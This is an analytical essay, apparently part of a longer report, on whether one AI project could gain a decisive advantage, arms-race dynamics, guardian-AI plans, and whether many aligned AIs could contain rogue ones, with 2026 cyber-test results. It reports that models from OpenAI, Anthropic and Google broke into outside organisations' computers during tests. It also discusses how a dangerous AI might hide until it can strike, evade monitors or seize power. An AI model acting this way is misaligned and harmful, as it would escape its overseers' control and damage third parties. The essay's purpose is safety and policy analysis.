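If an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in days, a small lead may be decisive. People disagree about whether this also holds if progress is gradual and several projects improve together over years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even then. He assumed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. A technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to overpower everyone else during and after the Industrial Revolution, so he reasoned that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough with AI, and that leads of that length are fairly common.

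In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) then withdrew a key step, because the same lead in ideas amounts to less time when everyone finds ideas faster. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 new ideas a year, which puts the rival three years behind. If the rival starts finding 1,000 a year, the same 300 secrets put it less than four months behind, and the leader needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

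Whether the leader can get them depends on where progress comes from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader makes new ones faster because it already knows more, and its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead is then almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

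Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if about 30 percent of the important research happens inside one corporation when the speed-up begins. He adds that if a company can take over a government through lobbying and similar means, it need not defeat that government in war. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the original argument, found a decisive lead plausible for a major country but not for a company.

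Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put both the United States and China at the forefront of AI, and cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which could mean that its lead is shrinking or growing. If rivals have sped up just as much, a fixed set of secrets now keeps Anthropic ahead for half as long, but its lead may be growing if the speed-up comes from AI that only Anthropic has.

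A project planning a pivotal act could easily misjudge whether it was far enough ahead to succeed. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

### How rivals would respond

A first mover also needs its rivals not to stop it before it finishes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before its adversaries do. Supporters of a race expect the winner to gain an overwhelming advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that those who have superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those who don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

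Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They conclude that racing would be self-defeating. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for others to keep up and undermined nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build such an AI as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader could avoid this risk only if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals failed to understand the stakes or believed they could win the race themselves.

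The same assumptions imply two more dangers. An AI that improves so quickly is especially hard to control, and if it could defeat other superpowers, it could also threaten the state that built it. Even if its owners kept control, they would have enough power at home to end liberal democracy. A winner would have to avoid war, then loss of control, then concentrated power. If, purely for illustration, it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 51 percent.

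Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it expects the other to. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so a reliable way to check on the rival could be enough to prevent a race. Kokotajlo now favours something similar. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he wrote with others, imagines the United States and China being very open about their AI research to prevent a race, according to Lawfare.

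Supporters of racing consider such cooperation dangerously naive. They would be right if a government wanted dominance more than mutual restraint, because it would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would attack. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not end a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might cause as much alarm. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race could create the competitor that Americans fear. Haste would also make the first AI less likely to be safe.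 *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

AI may never be able to neutralise nuclear weapons. Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez summarises two guests' view that AI could improve a first strike, but that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to reach. Nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 400 warheads would leave 20.

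If those guests are right, rivals have less reason to attack, but the first AI also cannot force a nuclear power to close its AI projects. If they are wrong, rivals have a strong reason to attack early. A first mover could avoid both problems by acting by surprise, or by sharing control with the states that would otherwise oppose it. Turchin and colleagues list one such arrangement, an "AI CERN" in which an international collaboration builds the nanny. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues more cautiously that people must prevent a takeover by a single AI from ever becoming plausible, because everyone with something to lose would fight it.

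### Who would hold the power

Wei Dai, who argued against MIRI's plan for years, thinks it was a bad plan even before anyone knew how hard alignment would be. He argues that the team would have relied on its own untested theory of ethics. It could never have been confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so launching the AI would have been reckless. A few people would have held power over the whole world, and most of the world would not have agreed to this if it had known. He also thinks the plan drew others into the race. Shane Legg first heard of human-level AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel.

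Byrnes replies that giving talks and making introductions is different from trying to build the AI, and guesses that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail. He accepts the other problems but thinks any project would have them, even an international one. The case for the plan was always that, although it was very bad, every alternative was worse, so a critic has to show that some alternative is better.

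The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous the world would be without a guardian. In the example of a hundred independent teams, humanity had a 13.5 percent chance of surviving twenty years. Even a guardian with a 40 percent chance of failing catastrophically would improve those odds. But if humanity had a 95 percent chance of surviving without a guardian, one with a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically would make things worse. People disagree widely about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and a small team that acted on its own estimate would impose the risk on everyone who disagreed.

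*Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* argues that people who mean well can turn selfish once they are sure they can get away with it, while persuading themselves that they are still helping humanity. The post cites Milgram's experiments on obedience, the Stanford prison experiment and atrocities by ordinary soldiers. Psychologists have since severely criticised the Stanford experiment, and none of these cases involved people chosen for their caution. But if the members of a team with unlimited power did turn selfish, no one outside the team could stop them.

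One commenter suggests fixing the AI's goals before launch, while its makers are still accountable to others. This could work for a sovereign AI, which takes no orders after launch, but not for an AI-empowered project, where people keep giving the orders. Relying less on the makers' character also means relying more on their having given the AI exactly the right goals.

### A development control carried out by an AI

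In most versions of this plan, the safe AI prevents dangerous AI by finding other projects and stopping them, as governments enforcing a ban would do with inspectors and courts. The plan is therefore a control on AI development that an AI enforces, and alignment matters because it makes the enforcer trustworthy. A safe AI used only to cure diseases would not stop others from building dangerous AI.

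One commenter on Wei Dai's post complains that many people take "pivotal act" to mean world takeover, and counts MIRI's work towards an international AI ban as a pivotal act too. Turchin and colleagues think that a United Nations agency able to enforce such a ban would need the power to use force, possibly including cyber or even nuclear weapons, and would in effect be a world government. A guardian AI would need similar reach, so most of the same objections apply to it. But it might search more data and act faster than human inspectors, with less help from the states it was watching.

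An AI that gained its position peacefully might avoid some of these objections. It could persuade countries to agree to a ban, or offer such good services that few companies bothered to compete. But someone would still have to enforce the ban, and commercial success would not stop a cult that wanted to destroy the world.

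## The case that many safe AIs can contain a few dangerous ones

Some researchers think no AI needs as much power as a guardian AI, whose makers would have to win power over every builder in the world before anyone stopped them. Every country has murderers and fraudsters but survives because most people keep the law and pay for police, hospitals and armies to deal with the rest. If most powerful AIs are safe, they and the people using them might notice what a dangerous one is doing, resist it and repair the damage. People would still build a dangerous AI now and then, but it would not get the chance to do irreparable harm.

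### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the simplest version of this argument in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019 with Russell, Bengio and others. He argued that if someone built an AI with dangerous goals, people could build a second AI solely to destroy it. If both had the same computing power, he expected the specialized AI to win, just as a shark or a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.

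A shark can beat a human only if the human is in the water, and a specialist AI would likewise have to find and reach its target. The virus is an awkward example for LeCun because humanity is the intelligent party in that case, and a dangerous AI whose only goal was to kill people would also be a specialist.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion for a different reason when he debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He disputed Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, arguing that progress comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which developers share, sell and leak. He therefore thought that no project was likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and that a new AI would join an economy full of others nearly as capable.

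Hanson wanted law to keep the peace among AIs. He compared AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, and thought developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for the harm their creations might do. Insurers would then test for dangerous behaviour and slow development where they feared it. He expected human minds copied into computers to arrive before other advanced AI. He thought these copies would not exterminate ordinary humans, mainly because that would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among the copies themselves.

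Hanson's argument doesn't require the AIs to have good values, only to gain more from obeying the law than from breaking it. But insurance is a poor deterrent against irreparable global harm, because no insurer could pay for it and there might be nobody left to make a claim.

Bengio takes rogue AIs more seriously than LeCun or Hanson do, and wants to organise the defence before they appear. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy, he proposed a network of non-profit, publicly funded labs governed jointly by several countries. The labs would study how to build safe AI and use it to develop countermeasures against rogue systems. He wanted several labs so that no single group could use its AI to seize power, and so that the others could respond if one lab lost control of its AI. The labs might have to keep some defensive methods secret, since a rogue AI could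 study anything they published. Bengio also wanted regulation to reduce the number of rogue AIs the labs would have to face.

### What the defenders would need

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the most detailed argument for containment in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). He argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, and that no absolute level of intelligence guarantees catastrophe. His example is North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, but today is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person.

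Barak treats compute as a rough measure of intelligence. Some compute goes to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to neutral, profit-driven uses. AI amplifies what both attackers and defenders can do. It may help one side more than the other, but he doubts that the difference is unlimited. Defenders who have far more compute should therefore be able to keep order much as they do now. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack rises faster than its size, so killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

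The defenders' advantage would have to be very large. When readers challenged him, Barak explained that he meant an advantage like that of the United States over North Korea, not over Russia. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), his argument depends on people being able to ensure that good actors have far more compute than bad ones. If ensuring this requires limits on who can buy chips, containment depends partly on controls on AI development.

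Containing North Korea has also been only a partial success. Other countries failed to stop it from building the bomb, and since then they have relied on deterrence. Deterrence works against a government that wants to survive and can be located, but it may not work against an AI that can copy itself and hide.

Defenders also need enough time. One reader of Barak's post expects superintelligent AI to produce about a hundred years of technological progress in five. That progress would include many lethal technologies, and the aligned AIs would have to find a defence against every one. If there were ten, and the defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of handling each, they would have about a 60 percent chance of handling them all.

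Barak objected that this reader was treating the advantage of attack over defence as infinite. The reader answered that the advantage only has to exceed what defenders can manage in time. Deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but nobody could have done it in 1825. Barak's best answer is that if aligned AIs dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. A head start helps only if a defence exists and people can deploy it in time.

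A large number of safe AIs is less reassuring if they all have the same weakness. One reader argued that AIs would be far more uniform than people because the most capable AI can be copied, so a mistake in alignment might affect nearly all of them at once. Another replied that different companies' AIs would still have different values. Suppose three AI monitors each catch 80 percent of dangerous actions. Together they catch 99.2 percent if their mistakes are independent, but only 80 percent if they all miss the same actions.

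Barak is fairly optimistic about this. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways connected to their assigned task, for example by cutting corners, and don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. A model doing a task and a model watching it therefore have no shared agenda and no reason to collude. He accepts that this could change as models become more capable, and recommends monitoring them throughout training to catch any change early.

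The defenders must also be allowed to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the possibility that LeCun's good AI "will not be allowed" to stop the bad one. The owners of an AI that does what they intend must obey the law and are liable for what it does. Breaking into a stranger's computers to shut down a rogue AI is a crime in many countries, even with a good motive. Governments can authorise such operations at home, but a rogue AI running on servers abroad would be harder to reach. If a defensive AI broke the law anyway, the backlash might be so great that it could continue only by taking over. It would then be the kind of singleton that containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

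### Byrnes's objection

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes supposes that careful people have already learned to build AGIs that stay under control. He is pessimistic about whether those AGIs could protect the world from an out-of-control AGI released by someone else.

One of Byrnes's main reasons is that destroying is easier than protecting. An out-of-control AGI might start a nuclear war or a pandemic, whereas its opponents have to keep billions of vulnerable people alive. The other is that defenders face constraints that attackers do not. Careful owners will limit what their AGI may do and take time to check its work, because they don't fully trust it. They also have to respect the law and public opinion, and they need permission from the owners of whatever they want to protect. An out-of-control AGI can steal, lie and blackmail.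 Byrnes concludes that a successful defence would probably require measures that companies and governments now consider unthinkable.

Byrnes's asymmetries are a problem for what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption says that people with aligned AIs can do whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, so if they start with most of the world's resources, they should keep most of the influence. Christiano himself listed many ways it might fail. The asymmetries are among the most serious, because a defender can't copy a strategy of threatening to kill everyone.

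Events in 2026 support part of Byrnes's argument, because safety measures held back defenders. Many network defenders found that leading AI models often refused to help them, because developers had trained the models not to assist hackers. But constraints of this kind are not fixed. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

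In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity funder Open Philanthropy, finds it plausible that a catastrophe would happen even if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, but thinks it is "not the right default guess". He hopes that careful developers will band together until they outnumber the others and can slow or stop them. Aligned AIs about as capable as humans could help by doing safety research and assessing threats, so a small lead might grow into a large one.

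However, Karnofsky also imagines governments acting before an attack, by enforcing safety standards abroad with sanctions, cyberwarfare or "even more drastic measures". His reply to Byrnes therefore relies on preventing many dangerous AIs from being built as well as defeating the ones that appear.

Barak would reply that constraints on defenders loosen in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments quickly imposed severe restrictions that few people would have thought possible a year earlier. But most did so only after the virus had reached their countries and people could see the danger. A dangerous AI that understood this would try to avoid causing a visible emergency until it was ready.

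*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that once many people have AGIs that can improve themselves, the first AGI to attack will probably win, by hiding while its intelligence and weapons improve exponentially. Starting with more resources would then help the defenders little. The argument is strongest if an AI can improve a great deal with the compute it already has. If it needs many more chips, it has to buy, rent or steal them, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

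### How investment shifts the balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that writers measure it in several ways, including the money each side must spend and the damage an attacker can do. A field can favour the defence by one measure and the offence by another, for example if attacks are expensive and usually fail but do enormous damage when they succeed.

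Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. One of their measures of the balance is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If a defender spends $3 million and an attacker needs $1 million, the ratio is 3.

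Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, although people often talk as if it were a fixed property of a weapon or technology. In their example, a country that builds a wall along half its border gains little protection, because an attacker can go around it. Doubling the investment to wall off the whole border therefore far more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

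"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, finds that in ground invasions and some cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels, extra effort mainly helps the attacker find places the defender has left uncovered. At high levels, the defender covers nearly everything. Their shorter article for War on the Rocks applies this to software, where a defender who eventually finds every flaw leaves nothing to exploit.

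In a simplified version of the software case, a program has ten flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
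|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

If AI improves both sides' searches from 10 to 50 percent, the program becomes less safe, but a further improvement to 99 percent makes it much safer than it was at the start. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate levels of search ability. If both sides use the same AI model, their searches will also overlap, and whichever side uses it first gains the advantage, which is a good reason to give defenders early access.

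The later, safer stage may never arrive if programmers keep adding new flaws. Barak's example of a nearly flawless program is TeX, a typesetting system whose creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed mistakes since. Few companies could afford to stop adding features. Barak hopes that AI will make programming so cheap that they no longer have to choose between new features and security.

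Defenders also have to invest in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) distinguishes leading technology companies, which already spend heavily on security, from organisations that lag behind. As AI improves, attackers become more capable, but a hospital that can't afford a security team doesn't become better defended.

Even steady investment may bring diminishing returns. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and undermines the defender's AI. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender invests more. At first, an extra unit of defensive AI may therefore reduce insecurity by more than an extra unit of offensive AI increases it, but the defender can lose this advantage by relying more heavily on AI. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, by contrast, heavy investment eventually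 favours the defence. The difference probably depends on whether attackers can fool the defensive AI itself. They can target an AI that watches for intruders, but a flaw stays fixed once someone has fixed it.

### Software and pathogens

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Besides finding flaws, it could give even a small charity the equivalent of a security team that works day and night. Companies can also send a fix to millions of computers within hours. If an attack succeeds, they can often restore their systems from backups.

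He is less sure about biology, where defence is much slower. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about a million in two months. AI can shorten the design of vaccines, but for COVID-19 that was already the fastest stage. Scientists designed the first vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but they needed most of a year to test them and win approval, and manufacturing enough for everyone took even longer.

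Having the better AI may not be enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that an excellent AI for predicting protein structures might still fail to find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. It also points out that a lead disappears when a field nears its performance ceiling. The outcome then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attack and that AI may increase that advantage, but a single study is thin evidence for such an important claim.

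Biological attackers also face physical obstacles. They have to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it without getting caught, which is one reason biological attacks are very rare while cyberattacks happen constantly. Defenders can add obstacles by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and can prepare by detecting new viruses early and improving protective equipment. Barak sees AI models' refusal to answer dangerous questions mainly as a way to give defenders time to put such measures in place.

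Some defences might hold even against a much more intelligent opponent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear forces to have countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But protecting weapons is much easier than protecting a population.

### The cyber tests of 2026

The best evidence comes from computer security, because researchers can test attacks there without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can take control of them unaided. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It finished all 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts.

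AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network had strong security controls and, unlike the earlier one, no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

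AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

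The test left out much of what protects a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network's computers had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise".

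Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

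Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding previously unknown flaws. With GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The best-protected systems could therefore still resist GPT-6 Astra, though the assessment did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

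Criminals are using AI too. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may reflect greater attention to AI. In guidance described in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC explained that the attackers in recent incidents exploited old kinds of weakness and did nothing that ordinary criminals couldn't do, but worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. In late November an attack that apparently used AI tools disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. The department coped with the disruption and kept paying benefits and pensions as normal.

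Defenders have begun using the same models to find flaws before attackers do. The British government's cyber coordination centre held weekly sessions in which staff scanned the government's public code with leading AI models and tried to fix what they found. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) says the aim was to learn whether the models' good test scores translate into finding and fixing real weaknesses.

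After a flaw is found, someone still has to install the correction. Haigh urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can monitor or correct them. He acknowledged that this advice was not new. Organisations already had the tools they needed, but many had not used them.

AISI expects that open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, may match the hacking ability of today's best models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. That would give defenders with access to today's best models a lead of about a year or less.

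### How often defenders would have to win

The Zero Energy test can't provide a value for d, which in the survival formula is the chance of stopping a dangerous AI, because it left out the people and AIs who would do the most to stop one. It also measured control of one company's network, which is far short of irreparable harm to the world.

The runs show that a strong defence contributes little when nobody is watching the network. All 23 completed runs succeeded. If we treat them as alike, we can be 95 percent confident that the network's own protections would stop fewer than about one such attempt in eight. Most of d would have to come from people or AIs who detect the intruder and respond. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which gives a good security team time to notice something, though the fastest run took only a third as long.

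Detection matters so much because an AI can try again. At $168 a run, $100,000 buys nearly 600 attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. If nobody is watching, the AI can continue until it succeeds, and d falls to zero. If each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of getting the AI caught and permanently shut down, then in 10 cases out of 11 defenders will catch it before it succeeds, so d is about 91 percent, however many attempts it can afford. To raise d to 99 percent, defenders would have to be 99 times as likely to catch the AI on any attempt as the AI is to succeed.

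Barak makes a similar point with a remark by his former colleague Butler Lampson that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. An alarm works only if someone comes and can deal with the burglar. Defenders who find one copy of a dangerous AI may miss others, and shutting down a copy in another country may require that country's help.

A value of d also goes out of date quickly. Zero Energy withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but none by its successors, so a defence that works against one generation of AI may fail against the next unless defenders improve at the same pace. The average across kinds of attack can also be misleading, because a dangerous AI can choose among them. If defenders could stop 99 percent of catastrophic software attacks but only half of those using an engineered pathogen, an AI capable of both would choose the pathogen, and d would be 50 percent.

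## Whether developers adopt safe designs without being made to

Defenders have less to do if few builders make dangerous AIs. Governments could try to compel builders to use a safe design, but they may not need to if builders benefit from using it.

### Why safety might spread by itself

The maker of an AI that deletes customers' files or leaks their secrets will probably lose business to a more reliable competitor. Injured people can also sue. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied, and OpenAI and Google face claims that their chatbots encouraged users who later killed themselves. Insurers that cover such claims have a reason to demand precautions. Russell also expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early on.

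A company that finds a way to make AI safer can publish the method, and competitors can then copy it cheaply. Some methods spread because they also improve the product. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is now standard partly because it made chatbots more useful.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and gives an example in which Anthropic promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI followed. But he adds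 that neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

These incentives are weaker when the victims are not customers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which AI models broke into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Customers can't punish a failure they haven't heard about, or refuse to buy a model that a company uses only internally. Still, developers sometimes respond to warnings. In September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers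 were worried about it.

A dangerous AI might also behave well until it could do irreparable harm, and market pressure would then come too late. Market incentives wouldn't deter a doomsday cult, which has no customers to lose, and builders who think the danger is imaginary will take only the precautions that make commercial sense. These incentives are most likely to work on builders who believe in the danger but fear their competitors. What those builders do depends largely on the alignment tax, which is what they must give up to make a system safe.

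### What safety costs

Safety measures have drawbacks for developers. A model that refuses requests or keeps asking for permission is less useful. Monitoring uses chips that could otherwise serve customers, and testing takes time.

If one company pays to invent a safe design and publishes it, other developers can read about it for free. But each developer still has to pay for its own monitoring, testing and delays every time it builds a new model, so even a published design could be expensive to use.

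Delay may be the biggest drawback for developers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

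### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects how much safety developers choose. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

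Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is small, the teams are almost equally capable, and skimping on precautions can easily decide the race.

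Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also makes the half of contests it would have won anyway slightly riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, so the team still gains by cutting safety.

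The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both continue until they reach 0.5, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. The general formula is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. At 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50 percent, and each team has a 25 percent chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50 percent if both had chosen complete safety.

This case is worse when teams know their capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half of that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the probability of disaster is 67 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader cannot set its safety level higher than its lead without letting a rival that takes no precautions overtake it. The average lead is one-third, so the probability of disaster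 is again 67 percent.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
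| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This doesn't mean that developers should hide their precautions from one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity.

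The formulas also show how much it could help if safe designs slowed teams down less. If complete safety took away a tenth as much speed, the effect would be the same as multiplying μ by ten, because c − s/10 ranks the teams in the same order as 10c − s. For two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster would fall from 67 to about 10 percent without anyone forcing them to be careful. This is a strong argument for research that reduces the speed lost to safety, though with five teams the probability would still be 22 percent.

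The results depend heavily on the assumption that the first AI decides everything. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, developers have less reason to hurry. But then the AIs built by the losing teams matter too, and the model leaves them out.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and would suffer fully from a disaster. A real team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the model predicts. But the model has only one race and no small accidents, so it leaves out most of what might make developers adopt safety voluntarily, such as learning from failures or losing customers because of them. It also assumes that complete safety is achievable, so its high probabilities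 of disaster come from competition, not technical difficulty.

### How careful developers are now

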